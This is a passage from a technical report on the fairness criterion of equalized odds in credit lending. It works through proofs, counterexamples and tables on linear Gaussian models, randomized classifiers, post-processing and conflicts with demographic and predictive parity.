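4. The first condition says that c isn't zero. If t were zero, s could not be, and the equation in step 2 would make f₂″ zero everywhere. The log density of E_X would then be a straight line, which is impossible because total probability would not be finite. So t isn't zero, and f₃‴ must be zero everywhere. The log density of E is therefore quadratic, which makes E Gaussian.

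5. The left side of the equation in step 2 is now a nonzero constant. The right side must be the same constant, so the log density of E_X is quadratic too, and E_X is also Gaussian.

A linear prediction can therefore satisfy equalized odds only if both noise terms are Gaussian.

Step 2 differentiates in A, so the proof treats A as continuous, although the theorem does not list this as a condition. With only two groups, the links need to cancel at two values of A instead of along a whole range, which allows some exceptions. Let q, b, c and d all equal 1, let A be 0 or 1, and let E_X be Gaussian with variance 1. Give E a density proportional to exp(−e²/2 + 0.3·cos(2πe)), which is a bell curve with a ripple of period 1. Moving from one group to the other shifts the ripple by exactly one period, so it looks the same in both groups. The prediction X then satisfies equalized odds even though E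 is not Gaussian. With two groups, every non-Gaussian exception needs a ripple whose period exactly fits the gap between the groups. The theorem is therefore not strictly true for two-valued attributes, although such exceptions are unlikely in real data.

### The Gaussian exception

If E_X and E are both Gaussian, f₂″ is −1/Var(E_X) and f₃″ is −1/Var(E). The equation in step 2 becomes

s · Var(E) = ct · Var(E_X)

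and solving it for α/β gives

α/β = (bdc·Var(E_X) − q·Var(E)) / (c²·Var(E_X) + Var(E))

Tang and Zhang state this result as a corollary and note that A itself does not have to be Gaussian. The formula fixes only the ratio of the two weights, so the lender can still choose β to make the prediction as accurate as possible.

An example with c, d and both variances equal to 1 shows why the cancellation works. The ratio is then (b − q)/2. Suppose applicants from two districts repaid the same amount, and A is one unit higher in the second district. The higher A adds q + b to repayment, so the two noise terms must together be lower by q + b in that district. Because the noise terms are Gaussian with equal variances, each accounts for half of this reduction on average, and E_X is lower by (q + b)/2. The credit score therefore differs by q − (q + b)/2, or (q − b)/2. Adding (b − q)/2 for each unit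 of A cancels the difference.

This depends on each noise term accounting for the same share of a shortfall, whether the shortfall is small or large. Suppose E_X instead follows a logistic distribution with the same variance. This distribution looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. The two terms still account for roughly equal shares of small shortfalls. But however large the shortfall, E accounts for no more than about 1.8 units on average and E_X accounts for the rest, so no single weight on A can correct for both small and large shortfalls.

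The following table shows four Gaussian cases with Var(A) = 1. The equalized odds predictions use the β that minimizes mean squared error.

| q | b | Most accurate prediction | Required form | Best version | Error, most accurate | Error, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | X − A/2 | 1.2(X − A/2) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | X + A | X | 1.5X | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | X + 3A | X + A | 1.8(X + A) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
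| 0 | 1 | X + A | X + A/2 | 1.2(X + A/2) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the second row, repayment is 2A + E_X + E, with a variance of 6. The most accurate prediction leaves only E unexplained, so its mean squared error is 1.0. Equalized odds allows only multiples of X. The best coefficient is the covariance of X and repayment divided by the variance of X, or 3/2, which leaves a mean squared error of 6 − 3²/2 = 1.5. This prediction still explains 75% of the variance in repayment, compared with 83% for the most accurate one.

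A nonlinear formula would not reduce this loss of accuracy if A is also Gaussian. Woodworth and colleagues proved that when X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, the equalized odds predictor with the lowest squared error is linear. They first minimized the error under equalized correlations, a weaker condition that concerns only covariances. The solution is a weighted sum of A and the most accurate unconstrained prediction, so it is linear. For linear predictors of Gaussian data, the weaker condition implies equalized odds, so the solution satisfies both. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) studies the same trade-off for general distributions, measuring usefulness by how much information the prediction carries about Y.

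In the second row, a lender who never sees A and fits the best line through the credit scores gets 1.5X, which happens to satisfy equalized odds. The same approach fails in the other three rows. To satisfy equalized odds in the third row, the lender has to favour applicants from districts with high values of A, though less than the most accurate prediction would. In the first row, the lender has to penalize those applicants, even though the credit score already contains everything the lender could use to predict their repayment. Two applicants with the same credit score, from districts one unit apart in A, get predictions that differ by 0.6.

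### Correcting a finished predictor

Woodworth and colleagues also show that the lender can start with the most accurate linear prediction and correct it afterwards, without going back to the features. Call that prediction R. The corrected version is

R − k · (A − R·cov(Y, A)/Var(Y))

where k is a constant that depends only on the variances and covariances of R, A and Y. In the second row R is X + A, k is 1.5 and cov(Y, A)/Var(Y) is 1/3. The correction subtracts 1.5A and adds half of X + A, which leaves 1.5X.

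*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the condition for any number of features. The review considers a jointly Gaussian model and a linear prediction with weight w_A on A and weight w_j on each feature X_j. Equalized odds then holds if and only if

w_A · [Var(A)·Var(Y) − cov(A, Y)²] + Σ w_j · [cov(X_j, A)·Var(Y) − cov(A, Y)·cov(X_j, Y)] = 0

where the sum runs over the features. This is a single equation, so a lender with two or more features can set w_A to zero and still satisfy it by balancing the features against each other. That gives a lender who may not use A more room than the single-feature model does. The review's closed-form solution has a sign error: it reverses the weight on A, which in the first row of the table would give X + A/2 instead of X − A/2.

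All these recipes achieve full equalized odds only if the data are Gaussian. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models in the presence of confounding latent variables* points out that many real variables are inherently non-Gaussian. Loan repayments are an example, because they can't be negative and many people repay in full. With non-Gaussian noise, Tang and Zhang's ratio still satisfies equalized correlations, and no other ratio does. A lender who uses that ratio and checks only covariances would therefore find nothing wrong, even though, by the theorem, some dependence on A remains.

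Tang and Zhang acknowledge that they have no lower bound on the size of the violation when equalized odds is unattainable. If the noise is close to Gaussian, the remaining dependence might be too small to matter in practice.

### What causes the conflict

The theorem does not require the hidden variable. If b = 0, savings no longer depend on the district, and the diagram reduces to A → X → Y. The theorem still applies as long as q and c are nonzero. The first row of the table is the Gaussian version of this case, and the most accurate prediction there also violates equalized odds.

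The Gaussian formula shows what does matter. The most accurate prediction has α/β = bd/c. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to reduce this ratio by

(qc + bd) · Var(E) / (c · (c²·Var(E_X) + Var(E)))

The numerator is A's total effect on repayment multiplied by the variance that A and X leave unexplained. If either factor is zero, the most accurate prediction already satisfies equalized odds.

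The same is true without Gaussian noise. If A's effects through the credit score and savings cancel, so that qc + bd = 0, then repayment is cE_X + E and the most accurate prediction is c(X − qA), which equals cE_X. Neither depends on A, so the prediction satisfies equalized odds. If instead the unexplained part E is always zero, the most accurate prediction equals Y, and a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

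Baer and colleagues also traced the conflict to the unpredictable part of repayment, and the linear model quantifies this effect. When q, b, c, d and Var(E_X) all equal 1, reducing Var(E) from 1 to 0.01 raises the required ratio from 0 to 0.98, close to the most accurate prediction's ratio of 1.

A hidden path alone is still enough to cause the failure. If q = 0, A has no effect on X, as with the interest rate that had no connection to race. With Gaussian noise, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only by adding A to the formula, as in the fourth row. With non-Gaussian noise, adding A doesn't work either.

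### If the hidden variable is a confounder

Savings could be related to the district in two ways. Living in a poor district may make it harder for a family to save, or a family's savings may determine which district it can afford. In the second case, savings are a hidden confounder, and the equation for H gives way to one for A:

A = gH + E_A

The equations for X and Y stay the same, and H, E_A, E_X and E_Y are mutually independent.

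If H and E_A are Gaussian, the two stories produce exactly the same distribution of A, X and Y. The best linear prediction of H from A has the slope

b = g·Var(H) / Var(A)

and the error it leaves is uncorrelated with A. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so H equals bA plus independent noise, just as in the mediator model. For example, let Var(H) = 1.25, g = 0.8 and Var(E_A) = 0.2. Then Var(A) = 1 and b = 1, and the noise left in H has a variance of 0.25. If Var(E_Y) is 0.75 and q, c, d and Var(E_X) are 1, the records match the second row of the table, and 1.5X again satisfies equalized odds.

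The formula is the same for a mediator and a confounder, but can be harder to defend for a confounder. In Baer and colleagues' insurance example, religion itself affects nothing. Suppose the insurer measures religion by how often a driver attends services, and predicts the cost of accidents from how icy the local roads are. Here q = 0, so the insurer could satisfy equalized odds only by including religion in the formula.

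Non-Gaussian data can distinguish the mediator model from the confounder model if the relationships are linear. After fitting Y to A and X, the analyst checks whether the leftover error is independent of A. The error is independent of A in the mediator model, but in the confounder model it is independent only if H and E_A are Gaussian. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models in the presence of confounding latent variables* cites an earlier result that non-Gaussian data from a linear model determine the whole causal diagram if there are no hidden confounders. *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012) extends the analysis to mixtures of Gaussian and non-Gaussian noise, and finds that some diagrams remain indistinguishable. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, cautions that the standard argument changes when there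 are hidden common causes.

Tang and Zhang's theorem does not directly cover a non-Gaussian confounder, because the proof requires E to be independent of A. Their method still recovers half of the result. Let W = Y − cX, which is the part of repayment that comes from savings and E_Y. The equation in step 2 now has the form

s · f₂″(p − sa) = some function of a and w

If a and w stay fixed while p varies, with y adjusting to match, the right side doesn't change, so f₂″ must be constant, which makes E_X Gaussian. (The alternative, s = 0, would require A and Y to be independent.) If E_X is not Gaussian, no linear prediction that uses X can satisfy equalized odds, just as in the mediator model.

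The other half of the theorem does not carry over, as a small example shows:

A = H + E_A

X = A + E_X

Y = X + H

Let E_A and E_X be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let H follow any distribution at all. Substituting the equations into each other gives

X = H + (E_A + E_X)

Y = 2H + (E_A + E_X)

A = Y/2 + (E_A − E_X)/2

The sum of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variances is independent of their difference. X and Y involve only the sum. Once Y is known, A therefore depends only on the difference, which is independent of X. The prediction X satisfies equalized odds exactly, even though A and Y are associated and the lender can't work out H. The example is contrived, since it needs exact coefficients and no noise in Y apart from H, but it rules out a version of the theorem that simply replaces the hidden mediator with a hidden confounder.

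### Groups with different spreads

In Tang and Zhang's model, A moves the centre of the credit scores but does not change their spread. Baer and colleagues consider a Gaussian model in which the spread differs between groups. The Gaussian exception then no longer holds, even if the lender uses a separate linear formula for each group.

Suppose that repayment equals the credit score plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and that the scores have a variance of 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2. Let μ be a group's average score, and let ρ be the share of the variance in repayment that the score explains. This share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 in group 1 and 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 in group 2. Among people in a group who repay the amount y, the scores follow a bell curve with

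mean (1 − ρ)μ + ρy and variance ρ

If repayment instead rises by β for each point of credit score and the noise has variance σ², these scores have variance σ²ρ/β². Baer and colleagues' formula omits the β², but their final predictor is correct.

The goal is to find unbiased predictions, meaning that people who repay y are predicted to repay y on average. Solving for these predictions in each group gives the following formulas.

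| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of credit scores | 1 | 3 |
| Share of repayment variance explained (ρ) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Unbiased prediction | 2X − μ₁ | (4X − μ₂)/3 |
| Variance of predictions among people who repay the same amount | 2 | 4/3 |
| Random noise to add | none | variance 2/3 |

The averages now match, but the predictions for group 2 are more precise. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to add random noise with a variance of 2/3 to the predictions for group 2.

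Noise is still needed even if predictions are allowed to be biased. Among people who repay the same amount, the two groups' predictions have equal averages only if the slope of group 1's formula is 1.5 times the slope of group 2's. They have equal spreads only if that ratio is about 1.22, so no pair of nonzero slopes meets both conditions.

The lender can reduce the error by shrinking the predictions towards the average. If the groups are equally large and both have an average score of zero, the best shrinkage multiplies the predictions in the table, including the added noise, by 0.6. The mean squared error is then 1.04 in group 1 and 1.36 in group 2, compared with 1.00 in each group for the most accurate prediction. Most of the increase is in group 2, whose repayments the credit score predicts better.

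## General conditions, and what randomization can rescue

A lender who cannot satisfy equalized odds with a linear formula might try a more flexible one. Tang and Zhang asked under what conditions a deterministic predictor of any complexity can satisfy the criterion, and whether leaving some decisions to chance helps.

### The condition for a deterministic predictor

A deterministic yes-or-no predictor divides each group's possible features into an approval set and a refusal set. Equalized odds holds exactly when the probability that a repayer's features fall in their group's approval set is the same for every group, and the corresponding probability for defaulters is also the same for every group.

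Tang and Zhang's Theorem 4 states this for any number of classes. Write f(a, x) for the output that the predictor gives to someone in group a with features x. For every output ŷ and every outcome y, the sum

Σ P(x | a, y), taken over all x with f(a, x) = ŷ

must be the same for every a. The features that lead to approval can differ from group to group, as long as the totals match.

The theorem also requires every possible output to occur in every group. Taken literally, this is too strict, because equal totals are enough. A lender who approves everyone satisfies equalized odds even though refusals never occur, and a useful predictor with three classes might never output one of them.

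Theorem 2 is the version for regression, with an integral in place of the sum:

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) · p(x | a, y) dx

The delta function δ picks out the features that f maps to the prediction ŷ, so Q is the density of that prediction among people in group a with outcome y. Equalized odds holds if and only if Q is the same in every group, for every y and ŷ.

Suppose credit scores are continuous and the lender wants the distribution of predictions to match between two groups among people who repay 6,000 dollars. It can always do this by stretching one group's scores. But the same stretching also has to make the distributions match among people who repay 7,000 dollars, and at every other amount. In the linear model with Gaussian noise, one adjustment works for all amounts.

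Both theorems restate the definition in terms of the features, but neither establishes how often a suitable f exists. Tang and Zhang call the condition restrictive because a predictor chosen for accuracy would meet it only by coincidence. That applies to a lender who ignores equalized odds, but a lender who wants to comply can choose f to meet the condition. The lender's freedom to do so depends on how many different values the features take.

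### An example where only constants pass

Tang and Zhang give an example in which A, X and Y each take two values. In a lending version with 1,000 applicants, X = 1 could mean that the applicant already has a loan elsewhere.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters (Y = 0) | 200 | 300 |
| Defaulters with X = 1 | 80 (40%) | 210 (70%) |
| Repayers (Y = 1) | 400 | 100 |
| Repayers with X = 1 | 240 (60%) | 20 (20%) |

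An existing loan is a sign of repayment in group 0 and of default in group 1. Because X has only two values, the lender has four possible deterministic rules in each group.

| Rule | Group 0: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group 1: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Approve if X = 1 | 40%, 60% | 70%, 20% |
| Approve if X = 0 | 60%, 40% | 30%, 80% |
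| Approve everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The lender may use different rules in the two groups, which gives 16 combinations. Only refusing everyone and approving everyone satisfy equalized odds.

A small change in the numbers removes the problem. In a companion example, 30% of group 0's defaulters and 80% of its repayers have X = 1, with everything else the same. If the lender approves people with X = 1 in group 0 and people with X = 0 in group 1, both groups have a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%. This predictor is right for 75% of applicants, compared with 76% for the most accurate one possible. Tang and Zhang chose these probabilities to make the two groups' rates match, and note that there is no reason to expect a match in real data.

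When X takes more values, an exact match between the groups' error rates is still a coincidence, but near matches become easier to find. With ten possible values, each group has 1,024 possible rules, and their error rates lie close together if no single value accounts for much of the population.

### Adding chance

A randomized predictor can reach error rates between those in the table. Suppose that the lender keeps the rule "approve if X = 1" in group 0. In group 1, it approves people with X = 0 with probability 0.68 and people with X = 1 with probability 0.28. Group 1's error rates are then

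false positive rate = 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.4

true positive rate = 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.6

These are the same as group 0's, so the lender satisfies equalized odds exactly.

The predictor is right for 60% of applicants. The most accurate unconstrained predictor is right for 70%, and every trivial predictor is right for 50%, so equalized odds halves the accuracy gain the lender gets from its data. No other predictor satisfying the criterion does better. Because half of all applicants repay, accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the true and false positive rates, and in group 0 that difference cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

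The most accurate unconstrained predictor approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Switching to the fair predictor raises approvals among group 1's repayers from 0 to 60 out of 100 and lowers them among group 0's repayers from 400 to 240. The rule "approve if X = 0" would have approved 80 of group 1's repayers, but the lender instead randomizes decisions about group 1 to make them as poor as its decisions about group 0.

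Randomization can also help with demographic parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example in which everyone in the advantaged group has identical features. A deterministic rule must accept all of them or none, so demographic parity requires the same choice for the other group, and half of the decisions are wrong. The best randomized rule that satisfies demographic parity is wrong for 37.5% of people. Without a fairness constraint, randomization never improves accuracy.

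For randomization to help, the amount of randomness has to depend on the group and the features. If a lender's predictions violate equalized odds, adding independent Gaussian noise with the same distribution to all of them won't fix the violation, because two distributions that differ before the noise is added still differ afterward.

### Continuous features can replace the coin

Suppose the lender in the example also records the exact time at which each application arrives, which is unrelated to everything else. It could approve members of group 1 with X = 0 if the application arrives in the first 68% of a minute, and those with X = 1 if it arrives in the first 28%. This predictor is deterministic and satisfies equalized odds exactly.

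Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that a deterministic rule can reproduce the averages of any randomized rule under finitely many distributions at once, as long as none of them gives positive probability to a single point (described in Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2017, *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*). Each combination of group and outcome has its own distribution of features. So if there are finitely many combinations and the features are continuous in all of them, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart with the same error rates.

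This weakens Tang and Zhang's conclusion that deterministic predictors generally cannot satisfy equalized odds. For classification, the conclusion depends on features that take only a few values or that give many people the same value. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) likewise finds that optimal fair classifiers need careful randomization when a noticeable share of people can fall exactly on the decision boundary. The theorem does not contradict the result for linear regression, because it does not cover a continuous outcome, which involves infinitely many distributions.

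The deterministic counterpart may be hard to defend because it may have to refuse some applicants while approving others with lower credit scores, or decide by an irrelevant detail such as the exact second an application arrived. An applicant could reasonably see that as no different from a coin flip.

### Adjusting a finished predictor

Hardt and colleagues showed how a lender can obtain a randomized predictor that satisfies equalized odds without retraining. The lender takes a finished yes-or-no predictor and randomly changes some of its answers, with probabilities that depend only on the original answer and the applicant's group. With two groups, four probabilities define the adjustment, one chance of approval for each combination of group and original answer.

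Any lending rule gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which we can plot as a point with the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. For each group, the lender can always reach four points by refusing everyone (0, 0), approving everyone (1, 1), following the original predictor, or reversing its decisions. By choosing among these four rules at random, the lender can reach every point in the parallelogram they form. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender must choose one where the two parallelograms overlap. Finding the point with the lowest expected loss is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

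For example, the lender who approved everyone with a good credit rating had false and true positive rates of 40% and 90% in the better-rated group, and 14% and 69% in the worse-rated one. If every wrong decision counts equally, the best adjustment is as follows.

| | Better-rated group | Worse-rated group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval with a good rating | 85% | 100% |
| Chance of approval with a poor rating | 0% | 23% |
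| **False positive rate** | 34% | 34% |
| **True positive rate** | 76% | 76% |

The adjustment raises the lender's wrong decisions from 410 to about 530 among 2,000 people. A trivial predictor that approves everyone would make 550, so the adjusted predictor, though nontrivial, is barely more accurate.

If the finished predictor returns a score, the lender has more options. Lowering the approval threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, tracing out a curve for each group. Randomizing between two thresholds lets the lender reach the area between that curve and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area shared by all groups lies below every group's curve, so the worst-predicted group limits what the lender can achieve for everyone. In their credit data, Hardt and colleagues gave each group two thresholds. People above the upper one always get a loan,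 people below the lower one never do, and those in between get one with a set probability.

When the outcome is yes or no, the lender loses nothing by working from the best possible score, which is the chance of repayment given A and X. Two applicants in the same group with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their other features. If a predictor treats them differently, the lender can instead give both the same average chance of approval without changing either error rate. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the best predictor under equalized odds can be derived from this score and the group.

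### Why constrained training does at least as well

Adjusting yes-or-no answers is less reliable. In Tang and Zhang's example, the applicants' chances of repayment are:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 57% | 75% |
| Group 1 | 47% | 9% |

The most accurate classifier approves anyone whose chance is above 50%, which here means everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. An adjustment that uses only the classifier's decision and the group can therefore only choose one approval probability for each group, and equalized odds requires these to be equal. The result is a coin flip with 50% accuracy. Adjusting the scores instead would recover the predictor with 60% accuracy.

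Woodworth and colleagues had already found an even larger loss in an example where the most accurate classifier repeats A and ignores X. Adjusting that classifier's answers to satisfy equalized odds leaves a predictor that is wrong for half of people, while repeating X is wrong for only 10%. They also showed that starting from a score does not always help. If the lender may use only a simple linear formula, the best formula can ignore X, and the score then contains no information about X.

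The alternative is to impose equalized odds during training, when all the features are still available. Tang and Zhang's Theorem 7 shows that adjustment is equivalent to constrained training with the extra requirement that, among people with the same group and the same original answer, the chance of approval must not depend on whether they will repay. The original classifier refuses everyone in group 1, so this requirement forces that group's true and false positive rates to be equal. Constrained training without the requirement can approve 60% of group 1's repayers and 40% of its defaulters. It does at least as well as adjustment, because removing a requirement cannot make the best available predictor worse.

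This guarantee assumes that the lender considers every randomized function of A and X, has unlimited data, and can find the best predictor. If the lender trains within a narrower class of predictors, an adjusted predictor may lie outside that class and do better. Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the best classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard in general. For yes-or-no predictions, they recommend combining the two methods by training on half of the data with an approximate constraint, then using the other half to adjust the result.

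Xian and Zhao (2024) defend adjustment in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. They point out that modern models often produce good enough scores, and they cite a proof that adjustment matches constrained training if the scores are calibrated finely enough. Both sides can be right, because Woodworth and colleagues' examples rely on scores or answers that have lost information about the features.

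### When randomization is enough for yes-or-no outcomes

Tang and Zhang claim in Theorem 6 that if X and Y are dependent and the original classifier is nontrivial, some adjustment of it is nontrivial and satisfies equalized odds. Their example contradicts this. X and Y are dependent there, since 58% of all defaulters and 52% of all repayers have X = 1. The classifier that predicts by group is nontrivial, with 70% accuracy. Yet every adjustment of it that satisfies equalized odds predicts at random.

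The proof has a gap because it assumes that the classifier's true positive rate differs from its false positive rate in every group. A classifier can be accurate overall without meeting that condition, because its accuracy may come from the difference in base rates between groups. The theorem is correct once the condition is added.

A lender who can use the features directly needs a weaker condition. With a finite number of groups, an informative randomized predictor can satisfy equalized odds if and only if X helps predict repayment within every group. If it does, the lender can start by approving everyone with probability one half, then adjust these probabilities slightly according to X so that, in every group, the approval rate rises by the same small amount among repayers and stays at one half among defaulters. If X doesn't help predict repayment in one group, that group's true and false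 positive rates are always equal. Equalized odds then makes them equal in every other group too, so the predictions carry no information about who repays.

### The proof for continuous outcomes

In Theorem 3, Tang and Zhang make a broader claim about regression. They state that a nontrivial randomized predictor satisfying equalized odds always exists when A, X and Y are continuous, Y depends on both A and X, and X is still informative about Y once A is known. The printed proof does not establish this.

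The proof is meant to construct a function f(a, x, ŷ) that gives the probability density of each prediction ŷ for someone with attribute a and features x. The first step constructs a non-negative function that satisfies the equality across groups in Theorem 2. This function may not be a probability density, because its total over all predictions may not be 1, so the last step divides it by that total. But the total can differ between combinations of a and x, so dividing by it can undo the equality.

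In the two-valued example, the weights for "approve" at X = 0 and X = 1 can be 0 and 1 in group 0, and 0.68 and 0.28 in group 1. The weights for "refuse" are all 1. At each outcome, the average weights are the same in both groups, so they pass the test before the division. Dividing by the totals gives the following approval probabilities.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval if X = 0 | 0 / 1 = 0% | 0.68 / 1.68 = 40% |
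| Approval if X = 1 | 1 / 2 = 50% | 0.28 / 1.28 = 22% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 27% |
| **True positive rate** | 30% | 37% |

The error rates no longer match. The theorem may still be true, and better weights solve the problem in this case, but the proof gives no reason to think that such weights always exist.

Even a correct proof of Theorem 3 would show less than it appears to. The theorem counts a predictor as nontrivial if it depends on A or X in any way, even if the prediction is uninformative about Y. For example, if the features include the second at which an application arrived, a lender could predict larger repayments for later seconds. This predictor would satisfy both equalized odds and the theorem's definition of nontrivial, but it would not help the lender identify who will repay.

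### A counterexample with three outcomes

The following counterexample, worked out for this report, shows that no modified version of the proof can cover classification with more than two classes, although Tang and Zhang say in a footnote that one does.

Let the loan have three possible outcomes: default, late repayment and full repayment. A and X still take two values each. The table gives the share of people with X = 1.

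| | Default | Late repayment | Full repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Group 1 | 20% | 60% | 70% |

The theorem's conditions hold because X is informative about the outcome in both groups and the base rates can be chosen to make A and Y dependent.

Take any one output of a randomized predictor. In group 0, let its probability be u₀ when X = 0 and u₀ + d₀ when X = 1. Define u₁ and d₁ in the same way for group 1. Equalized odds requires

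u₀ + 0.2d₀ = u₁ + 0.2d₁ (default)

u₀ + 0.5d₀ = u₁ + 0.6d₁ (late repayment)

u₀ + 0.8d₀ = u₁ + 0.7d₁ (full repayment)

Subtracting the equation for default from the one for late repayment gives 0.3d₀ = 0.4d₁. Subtracting the equation for late repayment from the one for full repayment gives 0.3d₀ = 0.1d₁. Both equations can hold only if d₀ and d₁ are zero, and then u₀ equals u₁. The probability of this output therefore depends on neither X nor A. The same argument applies to every other output, so only trivial predictors, randomized or not, satisfy equalized odds.

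With just two outcomes, the lender would have one equation fewer and could set d₀ to four thirds of d₁. Each extra outcome adds an equation, and the lender can satisfy them all if, within each group, no outcome's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. This condition requires X to take at least as many values as Y, so a feature with three values would usually be enough here. A continuous outcome imposes infinitely many equations, which is why the yes-or-no result does not simply carry over to regression.

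The counterexample rules out exact equality but not a close approximation. If the lender predicts full repayment whenever X = 1 and default otherwise, the groups' rates differ by at most ten percentage points at any outcome.

Software may not warn the lender of this situation. Xian and Zhao write the search for the best classifier, with any number of classes, as a linear program, and note that constant classifiers always satisfy its constraints. The program therefore always has a solution, even when only trivial classifiers satisfy equalized odds exactly.

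### Objections to deciding by chance

A randomized predictor can give different answers to two people with identical features. Xian and Zhao acknowledge that people may see this as unfair, and suggest accepting approximate equalized odds so that the classifier can be deterministic. Equalized odds does not rule out such differences, because it compares only the rates for whole groups. Tang and Zhang conclude that high-stakes decisions call for criteria with a closer focus on individuals.

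Applicants can also defeat the randomization by trying again. Tang and Zhang describe a client whose credit score falls between the two thresholds in Hardt and colleagues' method. If the client can ask the bank to rerun the model until it returns an approval, the upper threshold no longer matters, and the bank in effect has a single deterministic threshold for each group, which generally violates equalized odds.

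In the two-valued example, if everyone the lender refuses in group 1 applies just once more, that is enough to do serious damage. Reapplying doesn't help members of group 0, because the lender's decisions about them involve no chance.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, one attempt | Group 1, two attempts | Group 1, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 40% | 61% | 100% |
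| **True positive rate** | 60% | 60% | 81% | 100% |

The lender could record each applicant's first draw, but applicants could still go to another lender. A more systematic remedy is to replace the coin with a hash function, which always turns the same applicant details into the same random-looking number. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, analyze an earlier method of this kind. It keeps overall approval rates close to the randomized predictor's, but they prove that it can treat very similar people almost as differently as independent coin flips would.

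Wu and colleagues also consider drawing a single random number and using it for everyone. This treats similar people alike to the same degree as the original predictor, but makes the overall results less stable. If the lender in the example did this, it would have a 28% chance of approving all of group 1, a 32% chance of approving none of them, and a 40% chance of approving only those with X = 0. The error rates averaged over these possibilities would satisfy equalized odds, but none of the three rules would do so on its own. They therefore propose a compromise that usually gives similar people the same number.

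If a small change in an applicant's details produces a new number, hashing also lets a rejected applicant alter something irrelevant and reapply until the number is favourable.

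## Proofs that equalized odds conflicts with other fairness criteria

For a yes-or-no outcome, a lender whose features are informative in every group can satisfy equalized odds by randomizing. But when base rates differ between groups, any two of equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration within groups conflict, with a few exceptions. The proofs don't need a causal diagram, because the only fact they use about the population is that its base rates differ.

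### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The lender approves a share TPR of the repayers and a share FPR of the defaulters, so

approval rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the gap in approval rates equals (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the gap in base rates. In the first lending table, that is 0.7 × 30 = 21 percentage points, the difference between 66% and 45%.

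Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the decision carries no information about who repays. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyzes the conflict in the same terms to guide designers who must trade one criterion against the other.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the proof to scores and to whole sets of features. Some researchers have tried to remove every trace of the protected attribute from the data once, so that any predictor built on it will be fair. If the cleaned features have the same distribution in both groups overall, among repayers, and among defaulters, they carry no information about repayment.

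### Equalized odds and predictive parity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found an identity that links a group's error rates to its base rate and its precision. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FNR for the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. In a group of N applicants:

1. Np applicants repay, and the lender approves Np(1 − FNR) of them.
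2. A share PPV of approved applicants repay, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters for every approved repayer.
3. The group has N(1 − p) defaulters in total. Dividing the approved defaulters by this number gives

   FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if the lender achieves a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, its false positive rates will differ whenever the groups' base rates do.

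| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repayers (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Repayers approved | 350 | 210 |
| All applicants approved | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters approved | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 12.9% |

The lender could lower group 1's false positive rate to 12.9% and keep its precision at 0.7, but only by approving 30% of that group's repayers instead of 70%.

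Chouldechova studied COMPAS, where a positive prediction labels a defendant as likely to reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Equalized odds and predictive parity can sometimes both hold when base rates differ. Suppose some applicants offer so much collateral that they are certain to repay, and they make up 40% of the repayers in each group. A lender who approves only them has a precision of 100%, a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. This satisfies both criteria, although the lender turns away most of the people who would repay. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the two criteria are compatible at unequal base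 rates only if the lender approves no defaulters or no repayers.

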